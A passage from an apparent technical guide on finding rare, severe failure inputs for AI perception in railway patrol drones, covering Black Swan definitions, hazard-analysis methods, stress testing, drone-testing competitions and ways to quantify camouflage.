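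Al-Shareefy and colleagues prefer the term "Unforeseen Emergent Scenario", which they treat as another name for a Black Swan event. They reject "edge case" for systems of this kind because pictures have no extremes like those testers try in ordinary software.

One of their examples is a food delivery robot in Los Angeles that drove through a crime scene in 2022 after a cameraman lifted the yellow tape for it. The light, the distance and the robot's speed could all have been ordinary. Testing extreme values of any of these would not have included someone lifting the tape.

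The objection is correct for a picture as a whole, since nobody can arrange images of people from the least human to the most. But many of the factors that shape a picture have limits. In the illustrative domain, the intruder is between 20 and 120 metres away and the sun is above the horizon, so a tester can photograph a quadcopter at both distances and at sunset. Blur and contrast are measurable too. EASA's definition also works for factors that have no order, such as the background, because it depends on how often a value occurs.

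EASA acknowledges in its guidance that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic" definition, meaning one given in words. Its examples include weather conditions and the period of the year. Because no instrument can determine where "broken cloud" ends, EASA expects experts to review such parameters.

Testing every factor at its limits covers only the factors that somebody thought of. The face-recognition datasets without COVID-19 masks had missed a factor, and EASA's nearest term for the first masked face is "novelty". The two vocabularies are compatible because "edge case" describes how often a value occurs, while "unforeseen" describes what the engineers knew. The camouflaged drone, for example, was both rare and unforeseen.

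A model may perform worst in conditions well inside the limits of a range, as the aircraft detectors in AVOIDDS did in clear sky, so the limits do not show where it fails. Engineers should test the extremes first because they are easy to find, and then test between them.

### Rival definitions of a Black Swan

EASA defines its four terms without reference to severity, which is essential to a Black Swan. Machine learning researchers have kept severity but changed much of the rest of Taleb's definition.

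Hendrycks and colleagues discuss long-tail events "outside prior experience" without specifying whose experience they mean. A stop sign printed on a shirt may be missing from a car's training data, but it would not surprise the person who bought the shirt. Another of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and set off a feedback loop that reduced the value of shares by a trillion dollars within minutes.

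As in the Flash Crash, the systems can produce the rare event themselves, a possibility that a table of outside conditions easily misses. Two patrol drones from neighbouring zones could do this on a small scale if each misclassified the other as an intruder and both kept swerving. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that matching human robustness is not enough, because groups of people coped poorly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. On that view, "as reliable as a guard" would be a weak standard for rare events.

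Clymer and colleagues define Black Swans more briefly, as rare inputs that cause an AI system to misbehave catastrophically. Such an input may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. They distinguish Black Swans from distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of the evaluation.

Testing can miss a rare input even when conditions in testing and operation are identical. Suppose, using invented figures, that one flying object in 10,000 is of a kind that the perception model gets dangerously wrong. Engineers who test the model on 1,000 randomly chosen flying objects have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of that kind. If the railway's drones then meet 50,000 flying objects a year, the chance of meeting at least one of that kind during the year is over 99 per cent.

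This definition depends on the model as well as the input. If engineers retrain the perception model until it reliably detects camouflaged drones, those drones stop being Black Swans for it, even if they stay just as rare. A railway would also have to set a lower threshold for severity, because Clymer and colleagues reserve "catastrophe" for large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

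Neither definition requires the input to be unforeseen. The Southampton group's preferred name implies that it is, although the group also calls such a scenario a "less expected" situation.

### Misjudging an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that Black Swans can arise even without a change in the world, such as a new weapon or a new disease, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it does. They turn this idea into a formal definition.

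The definition starts from pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a*. Each pair has a true reward *R*, which is negative for a loss, and a true probability *P* of occurring. People perceive distorted versions of both. The function *u* turns the true reward into the perceived one. The function *w* does the same for probabilities, but it applies to running totals, which come from sorting all the pairs from least to most likely and adding up their probabilities in that order. If *F* is the total up to and including a given pair, and *F₀* is the total just before it, the pair's perceived probability is *w(F) − w(F₀)*.

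A pair is a Black Swan in this sense if it meets two conditions:

- **High risk:** *R − u(R) < −C*, where *C* is a large positive number. The true loss is worse than the perceived loss by more than *C*.
- **Rare:** *w(F) = w(F₀)*, while *0 < P < ε*, where *ε* is a small number. People perceive the event as impossible, but it has a small chance of happening.

In an invented example, the situation is "a camouflaged drone approaches" and the action is "continue the patrol". This pair occurs on one patrol in 1,000 and costs the railway 1,000 units of money. It is the least likely pair, so *F₀* is 0 and *F* is 0.001. The architect believes that it never occurs, so *w(0.001)* and *w(0)* are both zero. The architect also believes that if it did occur, the railway would lose only the patrol drone, worth 50 units.

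With *C* = 500 and *ε* = 0.01, the high-risk condition holds because −1,000 − (−50) = −950, which is below −500. The rarity condition holds because the perceived probability is zero and the true one, 0.001, is between 0 and 0.01. The approach of the camouflaged drone is therefore a Black Swan, even though such drones may have been approaching the line at the same rate for years.

The error affects what the architect buys. Suppose a second sensor would prevent the loss and costs 0.2 units per patrol. The true average loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit per patrol, so the sensor is worth buying. But the architect calculates that it would save nothing and leaves it out.

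The example also shows a weakness in the definition. An architect might know that the loss would be 1,000 units but still consider the event impossible. The high-risk condition then fails because the perceived loss equals the true one, so the event no longer counts as a Black Swan. Yet this architect would still leave out the sensor, and the railway would be just as badly off.

In *Position* (2025), Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee, an author of both papers, avoid this problem. They describe Black Swans as catastrophic events outside the system's current model whose probability is judged to be near zero *or* whose harm is underestimated. They formally define a Black Swan event as a large difference in true value between the plan that is best and the plan that looks best to somebody with a distorted view. In the example, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units per patrol. But this formula on its own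 does not require rarity. Overpaying for batteries by 0.8 units per patrol, which nobody would call a Black Swan, would produce the same difference.

The evidence that real disasters arise in this way is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite the collapse of Lehman Brothers, arguing that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the 72 hours before its bankruptcy. This is a debatable example of an unchanging world, because a bank that loses its investors' trust can soon lose its funding too.

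Their insurance example illustrates a different error. They write that most people facing a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 would pay a premium of 15, although the average loss is only 10. These buyers treat a rare loss as more serious than its average cost justifies, whereas the Black Swan definition concerns people who treat a rare loss as impossible. Both errors seem plausible, because an insurance buyer has a policy that lists the risk, while the patrol drone's architect has four incident reports with no mention of camouflage.

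Lee and colleagues also distinguish the true world, the world as people perceive it, and the estimate people form from what they observe. As observations accumulate, the estimate approaches the perceived world. But the paper proves that, under its conditions, the perceived world always stays at least a minimum distance from the true one. Similarly, ten thousand more patrols will not correct the architect's view if reviewers log every missed intruder as an uneventful patrol.

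### Whether a Black Swan can be on a list

If a Black Swan is unforeseen by definition, an event stops being one once it is listed. The Southampton method faces this difficulty because it aims to discover unforeseen scenarios and turn them into safety requirements, so each scenario it discovers stops being a Black Swan.

The difficulty is smaller if "unforeseen" means unforeseen by a particular person at a particular time. Al-Shareefy and colleagues seem to intend this when they call the robot at the crime scene unforeseen by the architect. The scenario then stops being unforeseen once the search finds it. Jin and Lee similarly accept that many Black Swans "become merely rare events once partially understood", and want engineers to keep shrinking the set of unknown or underweighted scenarios.

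The objection is right about the word, at least as Taleb uses it, but the danger can remain after somebody makes the list. Suppose the architect adds "camouflaged intruder" and writes "negligible" beside both likelihood and harm. The architect's beliefs about the event haven't changed, and it still meets both of Lee and colleagues' conditions. The entry could even make matters worse if a later reader takes it as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem.

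A vague entry is not much better than none. "Unexpected intruder behaviour" covers nearly everything an intruder could do, and a tester could not build a test from it without asking what it meant. A reasonable standard is that an input counts as listed once a tester could produce an example of it from the entry alone. For camouflage, "quadcopter in matt green and brown, flying below the top of the embankment" meets that standard, but "small multirotor, any colour" does not, because a tester could satisfy it with a red drone and a yellow one.

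Whether an input counts as unforeseen also depends on whose knowledge is considered. An input that the railway's security officer knows about but keeps secret is still unforeseen by the people who choose the training images.

### What engineers can test directly

Engineers can avoid much of this dispute by separating two senses of the term. In the weak sense, a Black Swan is a rare input with severe consequences, even if somebody can name it in advance, while in the strong sense it must also be unforeseen. The camouflaged drone is now a Black Swan only in the weak sense, because it is no longer unforeseen.

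Engineers can test the weak kind directly. For example, they can paint a quadcopter, fly it along the embankment a hundred times and count the detections. They may misjudge how often such an intruder will appear, but they can still measure how the perception model responds when one does.

They cannot do this for the strong kind, because planning a test means describing the input, and whoever describes it has foreseen it. Testers may run into an unforeseen input during a long series of ordinary flights. They can then repeat it, but only as a weak Black Swan. If they never run into one, they have learned little about inputs that occur much less than once in that many flights, as the calculation with 1,000 flying objects showed.

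Engineers can indirectly test how a drone handles unforeseen inputs by having one team build it and another secretly choose some strange conditions for it. Only the builders would not have foreseen those inputs. Good results would be some evidence that the perception model handles surprises. That evidence would apply most clearly to surprises like the ones the second team chose, and nobody could say what share of all possible surprises those make up.

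Official definitions of robustness have the same limit. EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". It counts edge and corner cases, deliberate attacks, and data unlike the training data as adverse conditions. A maker could meet that definition without showing how its system performs in conditions nobody could have foreseen. If the maker then advertises robustness to Black Swans, the railway should ask for the list of inputs that the claim is based on and the date each was added.

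## Searching for unusual inputs before they occur

Engineers have two main ways to add unusual inputs to their list before an accident reveals them. They can imagine how the system might go wrong, using a procedure that takes them past the obvious answers, or they can run a program that tries thousands of situations in a simulator and keeps the ones that end badly. Engineers can think of a factor that nobody had listed, but they can't tell how much it matters just by thinking about it. They can measure that in a simulator if somebody has built the factor into it.

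### Changing one part of a known interaction

"Think of something unexpected" is a poor instruction because it gives people nothing to start from. The Southampton method gives them a known interaction to alter. Al-Shareefy and colleagues begin with a safety requirement and break it down into interactions, each with one source, one target and one action. The architect then assigns each interaction a type:

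- **Control:** the source directly changes the target, as when the guidance software sets the flight controller's priorities.
- **Influence:** the source changes the target through something else. The guidance software affects the propellers this way, by means of the flight controller.
- **Appreciation:** the source cannot change the target and has to allow for it, as the flight controller allows for the wind.

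The "AIC" in the group's paper titles stands for these three words in reverse order. Each interaction also has a supportive, obstructive or neutral effect on its target.

The architect then alters the description in one of four ways, called "shifts", and asks what real situation would fit the result. A shift can change the type, reverse the direction, change the effect, or change all three together.

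The paper applies these changes to software that recommends evasive manoeuvres to a pilot. Normally the software influences the pilot. If "influence" becomes "control", the description fits a pilot under stress who follows every recommendation without thinking. The weather also affects the software. Reversing that interaction gives an aircraft that affects the weather, which sounds absurd but could describe a bug or cyber attack that alters the weather data on board. Changing the software's effect from supportive to neutral suggests a diagnostic mode that starts during the flight and stops the warnings.

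### The laser and the camera

The worked example starts from the Eagle Nest requirement for the camera to turn away from lasers. Al-Shareefy and colleagues find five interactions in it:

| Source | Action | Target | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perception | Avoids | Laser attack | Appreciation | Obstructive |
| Patrol function | Adjusts | Camera orientation | Control | Supportive |
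| Patrol function | Steers | Flight direction | Control | Supportive |
| Camera perception | Detects | Laser attack | Appreciation | Obstructive |
| Laser attack | Disorients | Drone | Influence | Obstructive |

They take the fourth row and change its type from appreciation to control, keeping the source, the target and the effect. Detecting a laser does not control it, so they also change the action from "detects" to "reflects". In the new scenario, a camera with a reflective coating on its lens turns to send the beam away.

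This result is odd for a hazard search because it describes a defence. To turn it into a hazard, the architect has to ask where the reflected beam goes, which might be into the cab of an approaching train. The paper does not address that question. The laser attack itself is the more useful discovery, but it came from the group's earlier work on requirements, not from a shift.

The paper works through only this one shift for Eagle Nest. In their discussion, Al-Shareefy and colleagues briefly mention a reversed version in which the laser "detects" the camera, meaning that attackers adapt to the drone's defences. An architect could extend this by noticing that if the camera turns away from every laser, anyone with a laser can make it look away, and an intruder could then approach from the laser's side. The shift would then have exposed a weakness in the safety requirement itself.

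Five interactions and four shifts give 20 questions for a single requirement, so 100 requirements of this size would give 2,000. Al-Shareefy and colleagues acknowledge that the number of scenarios is a problem and call for ways to automate the work. They also acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate description of the interactions.

### A list of 104 factors

The group's study of AVOIDDS, the dataset for avoiding mid-air collisions, uses the same three types to produce a list of factors. Al-Shareefy and colleagues go through eight steps, returning to earlier ones when a later answer requires it:

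1. Describe the unsafe behaviour. Two aircraft come into contact in flight.
2. Name the systems involved, which are the detection system, the aircraft carrying it and the intruder.
3. State what each system does that is unsafe. The perception model fails to detect the intruder.
4. State the primary purpose of each system.
5. Work out what the system has to influence to achieve that purpose, such as the pilot's decisions.
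6. Work out what it has to control, such as its own forecast of the intruder's position.
7. Work out what it has to allow for, such as the position of the sun relative to the camera.
8. Collect every factor that came up, define it and count how often the analysis mentions it.

The analysis produced 104 factors. Its additions to the AVOIDDS list include the birds, fog and sun position already described, as well as the pitch, roll and yaw of both aircraft, humidity, and the shape and size of raindrops. It also identified the possibility that a hacker changes the detection threshold or delays the warning, which a list of weather conditions would not include.

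Aircraft attitude is a useful addition. An aircraft seen from the front looks like a thin line with a dot in the middle, but in a steep turn it shows the camera the whole area of its wings. A detector could plausibly do much better on one view than on the other. Some of the additions are less new than they look. The group counts the intruder's distance among its discoveries, but Smyers and colleagues had already varied distance when they made the dataset.

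The longer list is weak evidence for Al-Shareefy and colleagues' view that the method improved their ability to predict. They did not test any of the factors on a detector, so nobody knows which of the 104 change its performance. An engineer could test many of them, for example by rendering the same encounter with the sun in twenty positions and comparing the detection rates. The comparison with the AVOIDDS list is also uneven, since Smyers and colleagues were choosing conditions to simulate, not trying to name everything that could go wrong. A fairer test would have two teams work on the same problem for the same number of hours, one using the eight steps and the other brainstorming.

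The count in the last step is harder to defend. The group treats the factors mentioned most often as the most influential, and the pilot's decision-making process had the most mentions, with 11. But halfway through, the analysts had changed the system's primary purpose from detecting intruders to helping the pilot judge whether the airspace was safe. Once the purpose included the pilot, the later steps would inevitably mention the pilot more often. The count therefore measures what the analysts wrote about, which depends on how they framed the problem. The group also treats rarely mentioned factors as possible sources of surprise, so either a high or a low count can make a factor look important.

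### Guide words and control actions

Safety engineers had structured ways of imagining failures long before this. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design one part at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words to what each part should do. Al-Shareefy and colleagues borrow some of these words to help architects with their own method. Applied to "the camera sends frames to the patrol drone's perception model", they might produce the following:

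| Guide word | Possible situation |
|---|---|
| No | The camera fails and the model receives nothing |
| Late | Frames arrive a second late, so an intruder flying at 15 metres per second is 15 metres closer than it appears |
| Part of | Mud covers half of the lens |
| More | The low sun overexposes the frame |
| Reverse | The model's output moves the camera, so a false laser detection turns it away from an intruder |

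A team can fill in a table like this in ten minutes, and most of the rows are worth testing. Al-Shareefy and colleagues object that HAZOP needs clear and direct interactions between components, and that its guide words may not make sense for other kinds of interaction. This objection partly applies to the patrol drone. When an intruder blends into the background, the frames still arrive complete and on time, so applying guide words to the flow of frames won't reveal the problem. "Less contrast" would reveal it, but only if the team had already chosen to apply the guide words to contrast.

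System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from harm and works backwards. It is based on STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. The analysts list the commands that a controller can give and consider four ways in which each could be dangerous. For the patrol drone's command to turn away and raise the alarm, these could be:

- The drone does not give the command although an intruder is approaching.
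- It gives the command because of a crow and turns into the path of a train.
- It gives the command too late, when the intruder is 50 metres away.
- It stops turning too soon and flies back towards the intruder.

The analysts then ask why the controller might do this. In the first case, the perception model may have failed to detect an intruder in view, and the analysts have to explain how. Possible causes include a dirty lens, glare and an intruder the same colour as the embankment. The analysts don't need to have listed the intruder's colour beforehand, but someone still has to think of it.

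Al-Shareefy and colleagues consider STAMP too dependent on a complete model of the system, and argue that it may overlook people and surroundings that have no direct link to a control structure. The food delivery robot at the crime scene might be such a case, because the cameraman who lifted the tape was not in any control diagram. But they argue in general terms and do not run HAZOP or STPA on Eagle Nest, so there is no evidence about which procedure would have found more. An architect with time for two procedures would probably gain most by pairing STPA with one of the others, because STPA starts from the accident and the others start from the design.

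### The most probable way to fail

Once engineers have listed some factors and modelled them in a simulator, a program can search the combinations. In adaptive stress testing, the program controls the disturbances, such as gusts and sensor noise, and looks for the most probable sequence of them that ends in failure. If *x₁* to *x_T* are the disturbances in *T* time steps, it tries to maximise

*p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})*

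among the sequences that end in failure. Each *p* is the probability of a disturbance given what came before it. Programs usually add up the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying, which leads to the same sequence and avoids extremely small numbers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the patrol drone raises the alarm once it has detected an intruder in two consecutive seconds, and that it has four seconds in which to do so. In calm air it always detects the intruder. During a gust the frames blur and it never does. The chance of a gust is 5 per cent in the first second and after any calm second, and 40 per cent after a second that already had one. The drone fails if no two calm seconds come in a row. These are four of the eight sequences in which that happens:

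| Seconds 1 to 4 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, gust, gust, calm | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 1.14% |
| Calm, gust, gust, gust | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.76% |
| Gust, gust, gust, calm | 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.48% |
| Calm, gust, calm, gust | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.14% |

The most probable failure is a single two-second gust in the middle of the four seconds. If the drone raised the alarm after any two detections within the four seconds, it would survive that gust, and the total probability of failure would fall from 3.1 to 1.7 per cent, but there would probably be more false alarms. The 1.14 per cent in the first row is the probability of only one path to failure. Estimating the total from a search that steers towards failures takes further calculation.

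Sixteen sequences can be checked by hand, but five kinds of disturbance over 60 time steps give nearly 10⁴² sequences, so the program has to learn which beginnings are more likely to lead to a failure. At first, the drone may succeed in every run, so the program has to learn from successful runs too. Engineers therefore give each successful run a penalty that grows with the margin of success. A run in which the drone raises the alarm when the intruder is 65 metres away scores better than one with an alarm at 100 metres, so the program tries more sequences like the first.

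Engineers can estimate the probability of gusts from weather records, but past frequency is a poor guide to an intruder's choices. For factors like that, it makes more sense to search for the worst case and ignore the probabilities.

### Competitions in finding failures

A series of competitions has compared programs that search for situations drones handle badly. The Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT) held the first in 2024, and since 2025 it has shared the event with ICST, a larger software-testing conference. For the 2026 edition, entrants to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* had to write a program that places obstacles in a simulated drone's way to make the drone crash or stray far from its route. The drone flies with PX4-Avoidance, a vision-based obstacle-avoidance system. Entrants could choose either venue, and the organisers ranked the entries at each venue separately.

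The obstacles are boxes. They may not overlap, and they have to fit inside a rectangle of 70 by 40 metres. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, set out the other rules. A program may run 100 simulations per mission while it searches, and then submits its tests. Up to 20 of them count, and each is flown three times because the simulator does not give exactly the same result every time. A flight earns 5 points if the drone passes within 0.25 metres of a box, 2 points within 1 metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. The score of a test is then

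*10 × average points ÷ (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)*.

A test with two boxes that always brings the drone within 0.25 metres of a box on a two-minute flight scores 6.25. The same test with three boxes would score 2.8. The formula gives simpler tests higher scores, which makes sense because a failure in front of two boxes shows a clearer fault than a failure in a maze.

In 2026, this score counted for half of the final ranking, and the variety of the boxes and of the resulting flights counted for a quarter each. The table below differs from the official rankings because Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results for three missions that all the editions shared, and added a program of their own. A test is "critical" if the drone's average clearance over the three flights is below 1.5 metres. Flight variety is the average difference between each flight path and the other path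 most similar to it. A lower overall value is better.

| Program | Critical tests | Variety of flights, by mission | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

TLQD came third, but it may well be the most useful of the four for an engineer who wants a longer list of unusual inputs. It found fewer than half as many critical tests as the two leaders, but its flights differed from each other far more. This matters because twenty tests that all make the drone clip a box at the same bend probably reveal only one fault. Varied inputs can still produce similar flights. The program by Shrinah and colleagues had the most varied boxes on all three missions, yet its flights were among the most alike.

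The 2025 edition received five submissions, two of them at the workshop, according to Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025). Failures counted for three quarters of that year's ranking and diversity for the rest. On the recalculated scores, a generator called Pseudo-Random ranked first among the original 2025 entries, ahead of several more elaborate programs. PALM finished well behind it despite finding more critical tests, 40 of 60 against 24. The scoring formula allows this because a test at 1.4 metres counts as critical but earns only one point, and extra boxes or a long flight then reduce its score.

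In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) introduced a drone-testing competition to draw software testers to drones, because they thought researchers had not studied simulation-based drone testing enough. The first edition allowed 200 simulations per mission. The organisers scored 20 randomly chosen tests from each submission and gave each of the others half the average score, which rewarded long submissions. WOGAN-UAV had the highest recalculated score among the original entries. It trains a neural network on the failures found so far and uses it to propose more.

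### What guided search costs

The program by Shrinah and colleagues shows how a search can save simulations. They first ran 2,716 random arrangements of two boxes along a straight flight, of which 265, or about 10 per cent, were critical. They then trained a small neural network to predict the drone's clearance from ten numbers, five for each box. The network takes far less computing than a simulation, so the program can use it to check large batches of arrangements. The program keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance, swaps some for more varied ones and simulates only the resulting set. On the competition missions, 375 of 900 simulations, or 42 per cent, were critical.

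The improvement is much smaller than fourfold when the training simulations are counted. The 375 critical tests took 3,616 simulations in total, and random generation at its measured rate would have found about 350 with that number. Training the network is worthwhile if engineers reuse it on many more missions, which is what Shrinah and colleagues designed it for. The two percentages come from different missions, so the comparison isn't exact.

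Reuse also has limits, because the network predicts less accurately on new missions. The program picks one leg of the new route, then rotates and shifts it to lie along the original straight line. The network's typical error was 0.50 metres on new arrangements along the original line, 0.71 metres on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, and 1.35 and 1.46 metres on missions that cross it two and three times. The last two errors are about as large as the 1.5-metre limit the network is supposed to help find. Shrinah and colleagues explain that a box placed beside one leg can also get in the way of another, which never happened in the training data. The program still found critical tests on these missions at three to four times the random rate, because every test that passes the filter is run in the full simulator, and a wrong prediction wastes only one run.

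### Searching for different effects

Earlier work on cameras had already addressed the difference between varying the inputs and varying their effects. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) built a program called Enki that looks for conditions that affect a neural network in different ways. In one of his examples, a network that classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly could recognise a car behind one raindrop on the lens but fail to recognise it behind another, and nobody could tell in advance which drop would cause the failure.

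Enki begins by adding random raindrops of different sizes and positions to the test images. For each drop, it records which of the network's neurons become active as a row of ones and zeros. It then keeps the drops whose rows differ most from those already in its archive, alters them slightly and repeats the process. After 30 generations, the archive consisted mainly of large drops near the centre of the image, because these produced the widest range of results. Selecting drops by appearance would have kept many small ones near the edge that look different but don't affect the network.

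Enki's conditions led to more errors than randomly generated ones and were spread more evenly between harmless and harmful. This held for small photographs of everyday objects and for street scenes from a car. Langford then retrained the networks on Enki's conditions, and their performance on artificially altered images improved. It also improved after retraining on random conditions, so retraining can still help engineers who can't run a search.

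For the patrol drone, an engineer could use a program like this to vary the blur, the raindrops and the brightness of the background together. The program would produce a set of conditions under which the perception model behaves in different ways, including some that nobody would have picked from the table. Simulated drops are only useful if real drops have the same effect, so the engineer should also test the model with water sprayed on the lens.

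### Generative models and Black Swans

In *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues (2024) propose combining simulation with generative AI. They say this can meet military standards of statistical proof and also uncover Black Swan events before it is too late. A 2025 blog summary with the same title describes three phases and the radar example used to demonstrate them. The radar flies at 1,000 metres along the coast of southern California and has to find moving vehicles among echoes from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter.

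In the *baseline* phase, engineers simulate the system under expected conditions until the statistics settle. The simulator produced 5,000 radar maps showing distance and speed. Of three neural networks, a version of YOLO did best, missing no targets, with an average error of 0.15 in distance and 0.38 in speed. These errors are apparently measured in map cells, which are 30 metres deep.

In the *excursion* phase, the team deliberately departed from typical conditions by increasing the clutter by 6 decibels, to about four times its original power. Performance dropped sharply, so the team enlarged the antenna from 50 elements to 200.

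The *Black Swan* phase uses a generative adversarial network to create scenarios that no human tester would have thought of. One part of the network produces artificial examples while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two train against each other until the artificial examples are hard to distinguish. In the radar example, the network produced clutter maps with realistic rivers and lakes in under 4 milliseconds each, compared with 900 milliseconds for the simulator.

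The generative network's speed is an advantage. If one map in a million caused a dangerous error, the simulator would need more than ten days to produce a million maps, while the network would need little more than an hour. But the speed only helps if the network produces rare maps about as often as they really occur. The network is trained to produce maps that resemble its examples, and few of those examples are rare maps. Realistic rivers and lakes are evidence that it can imitate typical maps, not that it can produce the unusual situations this phase is meant to find.

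The blog summary does not report that the generative network found any Black Swan in the radar example. The finding that changed the design came from the excursion phase, in which people decided to increase the clutter. The example supports using simulation to measure a weakness that engineers already suspect. The claim about Black Swans remains a proposal. It would be hard to demonstrate in the strong sense of the term, which requires an unforeseen event, because the network learns from known examples.

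### New factors and new combinations

Every automated search described here varies something a person chose beforehand. For example, the *UAV Testing Competition Dataset* lists the conditions set before each simulated flight: the wind, the positions and sizes of the obstacles, and the flight controller settings. A program could vary these over a million flights and never encounter a laser, because the simulation doesn't include one.

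Military users have noticed the same gap. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, points out that researchers have validated search-based testing of drones on ordinary faults and edge cases, but not on jamming or the loss of a sensor. It recommends making hostile and unfamiliar conditions the standard target of these tests, and argues that the existing tools would mostly be adequate for this.

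An architect can add "laser" to the list in a minute, but adding it to a simulator takes much longer because somebody has to model how the beam spreads over the lens, how many pixels it saturates and how quickly the camera recovers. If the model is wrong, the search will report false failures and miss real ones. That is a reason to test a real laser and a real camera on a bench first, and to simulate only after taking measurements.

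People are bad at seeing how factors combine. Most architects would list both gusts and the rule about two consecutive detections, but few would notice that a gust in the middle of the four seconds does more harm than one at the start. A program can go through thousands of combinations, far more than people will cover in a meeting.

The division between the two is not complete, because a simulation can lead a person to a factor that nobody deliberately built in. For example, the AVOIDDS detectors' low scores in clear weather led Smyers and colleagues to suspect that the contrast between aircraft and terrain mattered, though they had not set out to vary it. The images included this effect because the simulator drew the aircraft and the ground realistically enough for one to blend into the other. The program's output showed only a low score under "clear sky", so people had to look for the reason.

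An engineer who runs a search should therefore examine each failure, not just count them. If the patrol drone misses twelve intruders in a simulation and the listed factors explain nine of the misses, the other three are the best place to look for a new factor to add to the table.

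## The camouflaged drone as a worked case

Suppose one of those three unexplained misses turns out to be a quadcopter painted matt green and brown, flying in front of brambles. The architect adds it to the table, describing the paint in enough detail for a tester to copy it. Two testers could still get opposite results with the same drone if one flew it 30 metres away over pale ballast and the other flew it 120 metres away in front of leaves. Camouflage depends on the background, light and distance as well as the paint, so the entry has to describe the image that reaches the perception model.

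### Putting numbers on camouflage

For a camera, an engineer can describe the difficulty by the drone's size in pixels, its contrast with the background and its likeness to other things in view. The size follows from geometry:

*pixels = width of the drone ÷ (distance × angle covered by one pixel)*

The angle is in radians. If one pixel covers 0.1 milliradian (0.0001 radian), a drone 0.35 metres wide spans about 29 pixels at 120 metres, the far limit of the illustrative domain, 17.5 pixels at 200 metres, and 7 pixels at 500 metres.

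Those are pixels on the camera's sensor, and the perception model may receive far fewer. In *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025) report that shrinking high-resolution frames to a YOLO detector's 640-pixel input often left distant drones near or below the smallest size it could detect. If the patrol drone's camera is 3,840 pixels wide, this shrinking divides every length by six, and the intruder at 120 metres is only 5 pixels across. The table should therefore give the size after shrinking.

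Laroca and colleagues also ran the model on four overlapping segments, each 55 per cent of the frame's width and height, as well as the whole frame. That would bring the same intruder back up to about 9 pixels, but the model has to run five times per frame.

Contrast needs a formula that takes the background's texture into account. *Towards UAV Detection in the Real World* (2026), which presents a dataset of small drones, uses this one:

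*contrast = |brightest pixel of the drone − μ| ÷ σ*

Here *μ* is the average brightness of a ring of background 10 pixels wide around the drone, and *σ* is the standard deviation of brightness in that ring. For example, a drone whose brightest pixel differs from the average background by 30 brightness levels would score 10 against an even overcast sky with a *σ* of 3. The same drone would score only 1.5 against brambles with a *σ* of 20, because many leaves differ from the average by as much as the drone does. Most drones in the dataset score below 10.

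The formula can give a low score to a drone that is easy to see. It uses only brightness, so a red drone in front of a green hedge can score close to zero although anyone with normal colour vision would notice it. The score also depends on how tightly somebody outlines the drone. If the outline of a dark drone includes a corner of bright sky, the brightest pixel counted as part of the drone is sky, and the score comes out low.

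Likeness is harder to put into a formula. One practical measure is the number of other objects in the frame that the model labels as drones with at least as much confidence as the real one. Another is the number of mistakes people make when shown small cut-outs from the frame. Laroca and colleagues sometimes mistook distant rocks and plants for drones when they examined false detections on a hillside.

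An entry for the patrol drone might then read "quadcopter 0.35 metres wide, 5 to 10 pixels across in the model's input, contrast below 2, brambles or leaves behind it, up to three crows in view". The values are invented, but two testers who followed them would produce similar images. They could not set the contrast in advance, so they would have to fly the drone, measure each frame afterwards and keep those that fit.

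### Hard cases for other sensors

A drone that is hard to detect with a camera may be easy to detect with a microphone, so the entry also has to name the sensor. The table below describes the equivalent difficulty in general terms.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Hard case | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Drone and background radiate about equally | Size and contrast in the thermal image |
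| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Weak echo among echoes from the ground or from birds | Echo strength relative to the other echoes |
| Radio receiver | Signals between drone and pilot | Little or no transmission, or heavy radio traffic nearby | Signal strength relative to background |
| Microphone | Rotor noise | Distant drone, or a passing train | Loudness relative to background |

Engineers call the first of these hard cases *thermal crossover*. The contrast in a thermal image also depends on what else is in view, because most thermal cameras adjust the brightness of each frame to its content. If a hot locomotive enters the picture, the camera may compress the differences between cooler objects, which reduces the intruder's measured contrast with the embankment even though the intruder's temperature has not changed.

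### Drones and birds

The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge is a recurring competition for programs that find small drones in video. IJCNN, the neural-network conference that hosted the 2025 edition, lists weak contrast, long range, reduced visibility and structured backgrounds among the difficult conditions. The organisers gave entrants 77 videos in which the drones were marked but the birds were not, and withheld the answers for the test videos.

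Laroca and colleagues finished in the top three. They published scores for seven of the 77 videos, which they had kept out of training. The score is again mean average precision, and a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. The names below are shortened file names.

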